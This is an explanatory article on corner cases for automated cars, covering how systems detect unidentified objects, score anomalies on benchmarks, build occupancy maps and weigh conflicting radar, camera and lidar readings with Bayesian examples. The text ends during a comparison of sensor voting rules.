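# Corner cases in autonomous driving: unidentified objects, conflicting sensors and the choice to proceed, slow, stop or hand over

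## What is a corner case, and what can the car do when it meets one?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, from watching the road to steering and braking. A corner case is a rare or new situation that developers did not adequately train or design the system to handle. "Edge case" usually means the same thing. Each kind is uncommon, but there are so many kinds that a car on public roads will keep meeting them. Engineers call this pattern the long tail.

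Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h on an unlit road. Its radar detects something in the lane 90 metres ahead, but the camera shows only dark asphalt there. The echo might come from a dead deer, a strip of lorry tyre or a steel plate flush with the road, or it might be a stray reflection off a guard rail. The car will reach the spot in about four seconds, and keeping the same speed is a choice, just as braking is.

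### From the sensors to the brakes

An autonomous car may use cameras, radar and lidar, though not every car has all three. A camera records colour and texture, which makes it the best sensor for reading a sign or telling a child from a post, but it needs light, and software has to infer distance from the picture. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. It gives distance and closing speed directly and works in darkness and most fog, but its outlines are coarse, so a harmless piece of metal and a real obstacle can look much alike. Lidar does something similar with laser pulses, building a cloud of points fine enough to show an object's shape. It works at night, but dust and spray interfere with it because they also reflect the pulses.

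Software then processes the readings in stages. Detection picks out objects in the raw data and normally assigns each one a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that the software can recognise each one as the same object and estimate its speed. Prediction estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. Some newer systems combine several of these stages in one trained network, which still has to do the same jobs. At some point in the process, sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. On the dark road, fusion determines whether the radar echo is treated as an object. If the software discards the echo at that point, tracking has nothing to follow and the planner treats the lane as free.

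The car can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to react to a real hazard, and a false alarm is a reaction to a hazard that is not there. In *What Does Really Count*, Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) link corner cases to both errors, which they call failed detections and ghost objects. With given sensors and software, reducing one error increases the other. A system that accepts fainter echoes will miss fewer deer but brake unnecessarily for more guard rails.

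### Who is driving

The car's options for responding to the echo depend on who is responsible for driving at that moment. The usual scale, from the engineering society SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under limited conditions. The person may stop watching the road but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop.

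SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) accordingly reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. The 2021 revision clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). If a Level 2 car ignores the echo, there is still supposed to be a human watching who might spot the deer, whereas a Level 4 car may have no one on board who is facing forward.

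Level 3 and 4 systems have an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they are meant to drive. A developer can use it to keep a car out of snow or off motorways, but not to rule out a mattress in the road. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) explain the difficulty in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*: many corner cases are by definition things nobody would have put in the description.

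### Proceed, slow, stop or hand over

The car can proceed, perhaps shifting sideways to give the spot some room. That costs nothing if the echo was a reflection and a great deal if it was a deer. It can slow down, which buys time for the headlights to reach the object and for more readings to arrive. It can stop. The stable stopped state that a car goes to when it cannot or should not continue the trip is the minimal risk condition, and the driving that gets it there is the minimal risk manoeuvre. (The vocabulary is still moving. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported, and a draft amendment from the month before, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".)

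The car can also hand over. At Level 3, this means issuing a takeover request. At Level 4, it usually means remote assistance, where a remote worker responds to the car's requests or proposes a path while the car still controls the steering and brakes. According to Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, companies often set their cars to request this help when they detect a corner case or leave the design domain.

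Handing over, unlike the other responses, does not settle what the car does next. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. At 80 km/h, a car covers about 220 metres in ten seconds. While it waits for an answer, the car must still proceed, slow or stop, and on the dark road the encounter will be over before anyone replies. Koopman adds that the car has to detect when it needs help, and machine-learned software tends to be overconfident in those situations.

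### What counts as a corner case

Someone has to define a corner case before a car can be designed to slow down or call for help when it meets one. The published definitions differ in substance as well as wording.

One family of definitions comes from testing. *Corner case* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines the term as a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) uses "edge case" for a single rare value. Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) gives an example of a combination from Koopman's earlier work, in which an iced-over road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway occur together, though each is fairly normal alone. Testers seem to want more such combinations. In a survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 58.9% of responses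 mentioned a lack of variety in the available corner cases, and one respondent asked for a black animal crossing in front of a fast car in heavy fog at night. The weakness of this approach is that somebody must list the parameters beforehand, so it leaves out anything no one thought to list.

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case from the car's point of view, as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict. All three conditions must hold, so an aircraft that suddenly enters the picture doesn't count because it has no bearing on the driving, and a pedestrian behaving erratically doesn't count if they are too far away to matter. The proposed detector predicts the next video frame from the previous ones, measures how much the real frame differs from the prediction, and checks whether the difference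 involves a relevant class of object near the car's path.

This is the only one of the definitions that includes relevance to driving, which is a real strength. But the detector works from a list of 19 classes and counts only the eight mobile ones, such as persons, cars and bicycles, as relevant. A mattress is not in any of the 19. Bolte and colleagues acknowledge that the network will assign an unknown object to one of its known classes, and they leave the remedy to future work. The definition also does not cover a broken sensor, because that is not an object at a location. On the dark road, a detector that uses only a camera would flag nothing, because the frame looks as predicted.

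The most widely used scheme sorts corner cases by where the problem arises. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) defines five levels for cameras, from single pixels to whole scenarios, roughly in order of how hard each is to detect. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extends the scheme to radar and lidar and groups the levels into layers. The examples below come from Breitenstein and colleagues and from the grid reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022).

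| Layer | Level | Camera example | Lidar or radar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | Dead pixels after the camera has fallen | Broken mirror in the lidar |
| Sensor | Physical | Glare at the end of a tunnel | Black cars vanish from the lidar scan |
| Content | Domain | Traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel | Snow or rain in the radar data |
| Content | Object | A bear in a residential street | A dust cloud in the lidar scan |
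| Content | Scene | People on a billboard | A tree on the street, in the radar data |
| Temporal | Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | The same kind of event, over several scans |

Heidecker and colleagues added a method layer for failures in the learned model itself, such as those caused by gaps in its training data. The scheme also separates novelty from danger at the scenario level. Overtaking a cyclist is familiar but risky, while an open railway crossing may be new to the software but safe. The person behind the trailer is both new and dangerous. ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated vehicles, makes the same distinction by classifying scenarios as known or unknown to engineers and as hazardous or not.

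*ExceptionDrive*, a test set from September 2026, still describes corner cases in much the same terms as these layers. The layers don't account for what a particular car has learned. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) gives the example of a traffic jam, which the scheme lists as an anomaly even though the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. A second gap matters more for the dark road. The rows of the grid cover one sensor at a time, so a conflict between radar and camera has no cell of its own.

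Schmidt and colleagues proposed in October 2025 to drop the examples and define a corner case by the training data. Write *x* for a sensor reading, *y* for its correct label, and *P* for the distribution of readings and labels in the training set. Then the reading is a corner case if and only if *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0. This can come about in two ways:

- In a **semantic** corner case the picture as a whole looks familiar, but some part of it holds a thing whose label has almost no support in the training data, so *P*(*y*) ≈ 0. The bear is one.
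- In a **co-variate** corner case the labels are familiar, *P*(*y*) > 0, but the whole reading looks unlike anything in training, *P*(*x*) ≈ 0. Fog does this to a system trained in clear weather.

A corner case can therefore stop being one, as fog does once developers add foggy images to the training set. The "≈" also makes being a corner case a matter of degree, and a fog experiment in the same paper supports this. For a model trained on clear city streets, light fog was hard to tell from the training data and did little harm. Dense fog was easy to flag, and one model's score for labelling the image correctly fell from 75.8 in light fog to 68.5.

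This definition, however, leaves out relevance. An aircraft overhead, which Bolte and colleagues deliberately exclude, counts as a corner case for any system whose training images contain no aircraft. Schmidt and colleagues also exclude whatever a single reading cannot show, such as a child hidden behind a parked car, and they leave the role of time to later work. The definition uses the correct label, which engineers can supply afterwards but the car does not have on the road. It, too, misses the night-time echo unless the developers model the two sensors jointly, because an empty dark road is an ordinary camera image and a lone echo is an ordinary radar reading, so neither is improbable on its own.

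Koopman now defends a looser version of the same idea, in which an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data, however common it may be in the world. Heavy parkas count if the developers collected their data in summer. This definition is useful because it means developers can't excuse an embarrassing incident as "just" a rare event. But he also says that any mistake by the car, equipment defects aside, shows that it had met an edge case. Used that way, the term no longer describes a kind of situation that anyone could look for in advance.

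### Three different problems

For deciding what the car should do, the most useful division cuts across all of these schemes.

Sometimes the car detects an object but cannot classify it. Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. The sensors may well agree on the object's position and size, but the software has no class for it.

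Sometimes the sensor readings conflict, as on the dark road, even though the object may be ordinary. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do describe a car whose lidar correctly detects a pedestrian while its camera software does not. If the designers gave the camera priority, the car ignores the pedestrian despite having the correct information. Teaching the software more kinds of object would not necessarily help, since it may already have a good class for pedestrians.

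Sometimes the software recognises every part of a scene but not what the parts mean together. Koopman's example is a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let them cross if they mean to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

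One event can change from one kind of problem into another. If lidar confirms the echo on the dark road, the conflict between sensors is largely resolved, but the object is still unidentified. That is often easier to handle, because a car can brake for a solid object of a given size without knowing what it is. Size and position don't help with the stop sign, because the car can know both and still drive off at the wrong moment.

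## How does a car detect an object that it cannot name?

Camera software with a fixed list of classes will label a mattress in the lane as one of those classes, even though none of them fits. Most such software performs semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of the image to one class. Researchers mostly use the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a large set of labelled images of city streets.

### Why a strange object gets a familiar name

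For each class *k*, the network computes a raw score *z*ₖ, called a logit, which is high when the pixels resemble that class in the training images. The softmax function then converts the logits into numbers that work like probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

These numbers always add up to 1 across the listed classes, which leaves no probability for "something else". The invented figures below show this for a network with three classes.

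| Object | Logit for car | Logit for person | Logit for pole | Softmax value for car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real car | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 93% |
| A mattress | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 93% |

The mattress looks much less like a car than the real car does, and each of its logits is six points lower. But softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, which are the same in both rows, so it gives 93% both times. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that real networks with a fixed list of classes often label unknown objects wrongly and with high confidence. Labelling the mattress "car" would be a fairly lucky mistake, since the planner would at least brake. If the highest logit belongs to "road", the planner treats the mattress as a surface to drive on.

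One approach is to add a class called "other" and train it on whatever the labellers left unnamed. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier of this kind, which beat plain softmax at finding strange objects in general street scenes but did worse at finding obstacles on the road. The likely reason is that the class learns the particular unnamed things in its training images, and a new object may not resemble them.

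### Scoring how unfamiliar the pixels look

Out-of-distribution detection keeps the list of known object classes but also measures how much an input differs from the training data. Researchers call this anomaly segmentation when the software does it for each pixel, and open-set recognition when one system both names familiar objects and flags the rest. In each case, the software computes an anomaly score and flags anything that scores above a threshold. The methods differ in how they compute the score.

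The simplest score is 1 minus the highest softmax value. In the example it comes to 0.07 for both the car and the mattress, so no threshold can separate them. The energy score uses the logits before the division:

*E* = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

This gives an energy of −10.1 for the car and −4.1 for the mattress, and a higher energy means a less familiar input. Using the highest logit alone works nearly as well.

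An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately and then compare. Suppose one network is certain that some pixels show a car and another is certain that they show a pole. Their average is 50/50, and the disagreement suggests that neither learned anything useful about this object. Two networks that each answer 50/50 for a blurred boundary between a car and a pole also average 50/50, but nothing there is unfamiliar. Shoeb and colleagues write the distinction as an equation:

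total uncertainty = disagreement between models + average uncertainty within each model

Only the first term on the right should count as evidence of an unknown object. A score based on the total also flags pixels that are ambiguous but ordinary. In practice, they add, the terms are hard to separate. Networks trained on the same images can also produce the same wrong label. The ensemble that Chan and colleagues tested was among the weakest methods.

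Other methods compare features, the lists of numbers by which a network internally represents a piece of the image. PixOOD is one of the strongest. As de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe it, the software works in four steps:

1. It cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a general-purpose vision network turns each patch into a feature vector.
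2. For each known class, it measures the distance from that vector to the nearest of 1,000 typical examples, which it selected during training.
3. It combines the distance with the class's logit and works out how unusual the pair would be for a genuine member of the class.
4. It flags the patch if the pair would be unusual for every class.

PixOOD needs no images of strange objects for training, so developers can adapt it to a new setting with ordinary images alone.

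Reconstruction methods use one network to label the image and a second to generate a new image from those labels, then compare the result with the original. If the first network labelled the mattress "road", the second draws asphalt in its place, and the two images differ there. The extra steps make these methods slow, and complex or repetitive textures cause false positives.

A newer group of methods avoids the softmax problem by changing what the network predicts. The network proposes regions of the image, each with its own class probabilities, and a pixel's score for a class depends on how strongly the network assigns it to regions of that class. These scores do not have to add up to 1. If the network does not assign the mattress to any region, all its class scores stay near zero, and the method RbA ("rejected by all") flags it because of these low scores.

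To train many of the best systems, developers also cut objects out of a general photo collection, paste them into street scenes and teach the network to give these objects high anomaly scores. In an experiment by Shoeb and colleagues, this training raised average precision (scored from 0 to 100) from 36.9 to 85.4 on one test set of small road obstacles, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary classes by about 2 points. Shoeb and colleagues also question whether objects that resemble the training cutouts still count as unknown. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, such objects would no longer be corner cases.

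Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that training on pasted objects can also lead networks to detect foreign textures and overlook familiar things in the wrong place, such as a rubbish bin lying in the lane. To address this, they took objects from the background of street images and moved them onto the road. Adding about 6,000 of these images to the training data raised average precision from 92.1 to 94.1 on the RoadAnomaly benchmark. The finished system still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, apparently because neither their look nor their position had occurred in training.

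### How well the scores work

The benchmarks differ mainly in what counts as strange and where it may appear. Lost and Found (2016) shows small obstacles on German streets, filmed with the same setup as Cityscapes. One part of Fishyscapes (2019) has artificial objects pasted into street images, and another reuses Lost and Found. Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan because they found the earlier sets too uniform. Its anomaly track has 100 web images with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with 388 obstacles on the road ahead. The organisers keep the correct labels private so that developers can't tune their methods to them. CODA (2022) collects real corner cases for object detection, where software has to locate whole objects instead of marking their pixels.

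Most results use two measures, average precision (AP) and FPR95. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to a strange object, and recall is the share of the strange object's pixels that the software flags. AP summarises precision over all levels of recall. FPR95 is the percentage of ordinary pixels that the software flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the strange pixels. A lower FPR95 is better.

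| Benchmark | Plain softmax, tested by Chan and colleagues in 2021 | Highest AP in the same 2021 tests | Highest AP listed by Mu and colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | AP 28.0, FPR95 72.0% | AP 85.5, FPR95 15.0% | AP 96.6, FPR95 2.5% (LARAD) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | AP 15.7, FPR95 16.6% | AP 85.1, FPR95 0.8% | AP 95.3, FPR95 0.07% (MultiShiftSeg) |
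| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found part | AP 5.6, FPR95 40.5% | AP 64.9, FPR95 30.9% | AP 93.6, FPR95 0.5% (PixOOD) |

Obstacles cover only 0.12% of the pixels in the obstacle track, while ordinary road covers 39%, so a small drop in FPR95 greatly reduces the share of flagged pixels that are false. At an FPR95 of 0.8%, nearly three-quarters of them are false, and at 0.07% about a fifth are.

Claims that a method ranks first need some caution. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports its AP of 75.0 on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found images as the highest of all methods, but Mu and colleagues list two higher results, from PixOOD and from LARAD itself. Methods have still improved overall, and Shoeb and colleagues already considered the current datasets saturated in 2025.

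Saturated benchmarks are not the same as a solved problem. Pixel scores give most weight to large objects, so Chan and colleagues also count whole objects, with

*F*₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false regions and FN the number of objects missed. On the obstacle track, RbA has an AP of 95.1 but an average *F*₁ of only 57.4 out of 100. The best average *F*₁ in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues is 78.4, from a method with a slightly lower AP. They also point out that the organisers choose the threshold for these object counts with the help of the correct labels, which a car on the road does not have.

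The largest distortion comes from scoring only the road. Most driving benchmarks leave out pixels in the sky, buildings and vegetation. When de Martino and colleagues tested a compact version of PixOOD on Lost and Found and scored only the road, it reached an AP of 87.5 and an FPR95 of 1.8%. When they scored the whole frame, AP fell to 0.2 and FPR95 rose to 70.5%. The whole-frame score may be too harsh, because Chan and colleagues say that the dataset labels only the obstacles and the road surface, so some of the "false" detections could be unfamiliar things beside the road. A car also has little reason to react to a strange roof. But it has to find the edge of the road itself, usually with another network that can make mistakes, and a road-only score leaves out hazards such as a deer on the verge that could step into the road.

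### From false positives to alarms per hour

False alarms can be estimated directly from counts of false regions but not from a false-positive rate for pixels, because one false region may contain fifty pixels or fifty thousand. At the most lenient overlap setting, the best method in the 2021 tests by Chan and colleagues produced 151 false regions in the 327 images of the obstacle track, or 0.46 per image. At 25 frames per second, the rate De Martino and colleagues aim for, a car processes 90,000 images an hour, which would give about 41,600 false regions.

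Most of those would be the same stain or shadow in one frame after another. If each lasted five seconds, there would be about 330 separate alarms an hour, or one every 11 seconds. This estimate is rough. An ordinary road should give fewer alarms, because the images contain unusually varied road surfaces, and newer methods have raised the best average *F*₁ on this track from 54.2 to 78.4. Even so, a car could not brake for every alarm at anything like this rate. Raising the threshold would reduce the alarms, but at this setting the method already missed 136 of the 388 obstacles or covered too little of them to count.

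Software can require a flag to persist for several frames before the car reacts. This removes flicker but not a stain that looks strange in every frame, and the car keeps moving during the wait. At 80 km/h it moves about 1.6 metres between frames with LARAD, which processes 13.8 frames per second on a powerful desktop graphics card. De Martino and colleagues sped PixOOD up from about 4 to 75 frames per second on a computer small enough for a vehicle, partly by rewriting a slow calculation. They reached that speed with images only 640 pixels wide, and distant objects are harder to detect in smaller images. In their tests on railway scenes with artificial obstacles, reducing the width from 1,792 pixels to 640 lowered one version's AP from 43.6 to 39.5 and another's from 56.8 to 10.6.

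*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, considers lidar promising for detecting unknown objects. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) tested lidar methods trained only on familiar classes. The unknown objects were real ladders, shopping carts, cardboard boxes and other items on or beside the road, in conditions that included night, rain and snow. When set to catch 95% of the lidar points on unknown objects, the best method also flagged 32.7% of the points on familiar ones, a measure called FPR95. Adding camera images improved recognition of familiar classes in ordinary scenes but did not consistently help find the unknown objects.

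These results are for single lidar scans, and methods that use several consecutive scans could do better. The car also does not always need to solve a task this hard. A ladder on the road returns laser pulses from a place that should be empty, whether or not the software recognises the points as unfamiliar.

### Asking only whether the space is occupied

The second remedy uses that fact directly. In the simplest version, lidar clustering, the software estimates the road surface, removes the points that lie on it and groups the remaining points that are close together. It treats each group as an obstacle with a position and a size. The procedure doesn't assign a class to a mattress or a car, but the tracker can follow either.

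Free-space estimation looks for places where the car has evidence that it can drive, instead of looking for objects. If a laser pulse travels 40 metres before it hits an object, its path was empty at that moment. The space behind the object remains unknown because no pulse reached it. An occupancy grid records this information by dividing the surroundings into cells and storing the probability that each one is occupied.

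The update is a short calculation. Take a cell that starts at even odds, and a sensor whose "hit" multiplies the odds of something being there by 7/3. (On its own, one hit would make the probability 70%.) If the sensor's errors are independent, three hits give

(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a probability of about 93%.

If the next pulse passes straight through the cell, the odds fall by the same factor, to 5.4, and the probability to about 84%. A single stray reflection or missed reading is therefore not enough to create or erase a firm obstacle, but the car takes a few readings to register a real change. The calculation also assumes that errors in the readings are independent, which is optimistic because a shiny guard rail can cause the same false echo every time.

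Cameras can do a version of this as well. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan defines its task as separating drivable road from any object on it, whether or not the object belongs to a known class. One method in the 2021 tests, road inpainting, predicts how a patch of road should look from its surroundings and compares the prediction with the image. If the two differ, the patch probably contains something else. At the lenient setting, the method missed 79 of the 388 obstacles, the fewest of any method, but it produced 580 false regions, nearly four times as many as the method with the best overall score. Cracks, markings and wet patches can cause false detections because they also look different from the road around them.

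Occupancy networks extend the grid to three dimensions. They take camera images, sometimes with lidar data, and estimate whether each small cube of space is occupied. Developers usually make the training labels by merging many lidar scans, so the network can learn to infer solid shapes from camera images alone. The third dimension helps with overhanging loads and open lorry tailgates, which a flat grid represents badly. But the network still depends on its training examples even though it doesn't have to name objects, so it may miss an object that looks very different from them.

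It is harder to judge how well occupancy prediction handles very strange objects than how well anomaly scores do. Yan and colleagues list occupancy prediction with known and unknown objects as a future extension of their benchmark. For now, the case for occupancy prediction rests more on its sound logic. A car that plans to drive only through space it has measured as empty does not need a complete list of the objects that might be there.

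### What an occupancy map misses and what it cannot judge

Lidar can miss thin objects that fall between its measurements. A typical lidar sends its pulses in horizontal rows, and if the rows are 0.35 degrees apart, they are about 18 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres. A horizontal chain 2 centimetres thick then has roughly a one-in-nine chance of lying on a row at any moment. Even a direct hit may return little light, because part of the pulse continues past the chain. A program that removes isolated points as noise could then delete the only points that show the chain. Robotaxis have struck chains and gates, although a missed measurement is only one possible cause.

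Low debris poses the same problem with height. On the dark road at 90 metres, the rows in this example are 55 centimetres apart. A strip of lorry tyre 12 centimetres high is certain to be hit by a row only within about 20 metres, a distance the car covers in less than a second at 80 km/h. The software may also mistake the few points it gets for a bump in the road surface and remove them. Removing points more cautiously would keep the tyre, but also more kerbs, patches and speed bumps.

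Standing water can look like free space. A smooth surface reflects most of a slanting laser pulse away from the car, so the lidar may receive no return, or may record a mirror image of something above the road. Treating missing returns as empty space would be dangerous, but treating them all as obstacles would stop the car for a harmless wet patch. Even a perfect measurement of the water's surface doesn't show how deep the water is, which determines whether the car can cross a flooded road. A pothole creates a similar difficulty because the hazard lies below the road surface.

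Some things occupy space but hardly matter. A plastic bag drifting across the lane or a cloud of exhaust can fill the same grid cells as a rock. The benchmarks do little to separate harmless objects from dangerous ones. SegmentMeIfYouCan counts both stuffed toys and tree stumps as obstacles, and DriveOSS puts foam blocks and metal barriers in one "outlier" class. That is reasonable for testing detection, but a car with a lorry close behind should not brake as hard for a foam block as for a metal barrier.

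Motion helps a little, because an object that lifts and changes shape in the wind is unlikely to be a rock. Shoeb and colleagues note that an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo, since the animal may move into the path the car has chosen to avoid it. If an object is still and its weight is uncertain, the map provides no further help. The car has to estimate what the object is made of, which is again a recognition problem. Some developers now use vision-language models for this, which are networks that relate images to written descriptions.

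## What should the car believe when its sensors disagree?

Working out what an object is made of is useful only if the object exists. On the dark road, the software has to combine the radar echo and the empty camera image into one probability that something solid is in the lane. "Belief" here means only that probability.

### How cameras, radar and lidar fail

Sensors often disagree because a condition that impairs one sensor has little effect on another. The table lists the usual effects, which vary with the hardware.

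| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare from a low sun | Overexposed areas hide whatever is in them | Little effect | Usually some loss of range |
| Darkness | Dark objects beyond the headlights disappear | No effect | No effect |
| Sign or bridge above the road | Usually visible as what it is | Strong echo, which a radar that measures height poorly may place in the lane | Height is measurable, but easy to misjudge near the top of a hill |
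| Multipath (a signal bounces off a second surface on its way back) | Reflections in glass or wet asphalt can look like objects | Ghost objects, often near guard rails | Mirror images behind glass or below a wet road |
| Spray from a lorry | Droplets on the lens blur the picture | Little effect | False points and a shorter range |
| Picture of cyclists on a van | Software may detect real cyclists | One large metal object | One flat surface |

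The van is a real example. Researchers at Cognata, which builds driving simulators, found that camera software mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for actual cyclists, according to MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded*. Cognata's chief executive, Danny Atsmon, added that lidar cannot sense glass and that radar senses mainly metal. (Car radar can also detect people and animals, but their echoes are weaker.)

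In most rows of the table, at least one sensor still works, which is the basic reason to fit several kinds. But the car also has to identify which row matches its current conditions. On a clear afternoon, a camera image that shows no obstacle is good evidence that the lane is empty, but it is very poor evidence when the camera faces a low sun.

### Are the two readings about the same object?

Software can combine sensor data early or late. In early fusion, it merges the raw readings, or features that a network has extracted from them, before looking for objects. In late fusion, it detects objects separately for each sensor and then merges the lists. Many systems do some of both.

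Early fusion makes better use of faint evidence. A dim shape in the camera image and six laser points may each be too weak to count as a detection, but together they may be enough. With late fusion, the software could discard both before comparing them. But late fusion lets engineers see which sensor supports which object, whereas an early-fusion network resolves conflicts internally, using a weighting it learned in training. That weighting may be poor if the training data contained few scenes in which the camera was blind and the radar was right.

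Late fusion also needs a way to match the lists. The usual first step is gating, in which the software rejects any match that is too far from the expected position. It measures "too far" with the Mahalanobis distance *d*, which takes account of how large an error is normal in each direction:

*d*² = (*z* − *ẑ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *ẑ*)

Here *z* is the measured position, *ẑ* is the position predicted from earlier readings, and *S* is a matrix describing the expected errors. If the errors along and across the road are unrelated, the formula reduces to dividing each error by its typical size, squaring the results and adding them.

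Suppose the typical error is 0.5 metres along the road and 2 metres across it, because radar measures distance more accurately than sideways position. One detection lies 1 metre farther along the road than predicted and 2 metres to the side, so *d*² = 4 + 1 = 5. Another lies 2 metres farther along and 1 metre to the side, so *d*² = 16 + 0.25 = 16.25. Both are 2.24 metres from the predicted position. With the gate at 5.99, which lets through 95% of true matches, the software accepts only the first detection.

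A gate that is too narrow creates disagreements, because the car lists one object as two, each supported by one sensor. Making the gate too wide hides disagreements, for example by merging a pedestrian with the parked van beside them. If two sensors take their readings 50 milliseconds apart and the software does not correct for it, a car at 80 km/h will place a stationary object 1.1 metres off. That error alone would give a *d*² of 4.9 in the example above.

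### Working out the probability

Once the software has matched the readings, it can combine them with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(readings if there is an obstacle) / P(readings if there is none)

If the sensors' errors are independent, the software can multiply in each sensor's contribution separately. In the example below, which uses invented figures, the chance of an obstacle in a given stretch of lane is 1 in 10,000 before any readings.

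| Sensor | Reports an object when there is one | Reports an object when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Camera, clear view | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Camera, in glare | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Lidar | 0.95 | 0.001 |

Among a million such stretches, 100 would contain an obstacle. The radar would report 90 of these, but it would also report an object in 9,999 of the 999,900 empty stretches. Each further reading leaves fewer stretches in both groups.

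| Readings | Stretches with an obstacle | Empty stretches | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar reports an object | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Radar reports an object, camera with a clear view reports nothing | 18 | 9,899 | 0.18% |
| The same, and lidar reports an object | 17.1 | 9.9 | 63% |
| Radar reports an object, camera in glare reports nothing, no lidar | 81 | 9,899 | 0.8% |

The radar catches 90% of obstacles, but its report alone brings the probability of an obstacle to less than 1%, because empty road is so much more common than obstructed road. The lidar makes a large difference mainly because its false-alarm rate is a tenth of the radar's.

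Glare makes an empty camera image weaker evidence that the road is clear. With a clear view, an empty image divides the odds of an obstacle by about five. In glare, it reduces them by only 9%, because the camera would probably have missed a real obstacle anyway. Software that uses the clear-view figures in glare would calculate a 0.18% probability of an obstacle when the correct figure is 0.8%, an underestimate by a factor of more than four. Whether the car should brake also depends on how much harm could come from braking needlessly or from failing to brake for a real obstacle.

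The prior probability that something is on the road matters as much as the sensor readings. If another car has just reported debris on this stretch and the prior is 1 in 100, the same radar report and clear but empty camera image give a probability of 15.5% instead of 0.18%.

Developers have to measure these error rates separately for conditions such as rain, glare and darkness, and rare combinations of conditions are the hardest to measure. Simulation only partly solves this problem. Kowol (2023), in *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion*, generated many corner cases in a simulator but used real recordings to study camera and radar at night, because radar is difficult to simulate with physical accuracy.

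As in the occupancy grid, 20 echoes a second from the same guard rail are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Readings from a new position are more useful. As the car approaches, a multipath ghost may jump or disappear, while a real object stays where it is. Once the headlights reach the spot, an empty camera image is much better evidence that the lane is clear.

### Why a majority vote is not enough

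On the dark road, a vote between radar and camera alone is a tie. Three sensors always produce a majority, but the same two-to-one result can correspond to very different probabilities. These probabilities use the figures above and assume the camera has a clear view.

| Report an object | Reports nothing | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and lidar | Camera | 63% |
| Camera and lidar | Radar | 43% |
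| Radar and camera | Lidar | 3.5% |

A vote among the sensors treats the three cases alike and gives a camera in full glare the same weight as one with a clear view.

Engineers call such rules *k*-out-of-*n*, meaning that at least *k* of the *n* sensors must agree. Changing *k* only exchanges one kind of error for the other:

| Rule | Real obstacles missed | Empty stretches causing a false alarm |
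|---|---|---|
| At least one of three sensors | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| At least two of three | 3.3% | 0.012% |
| All three | 32% | 0.00001% |

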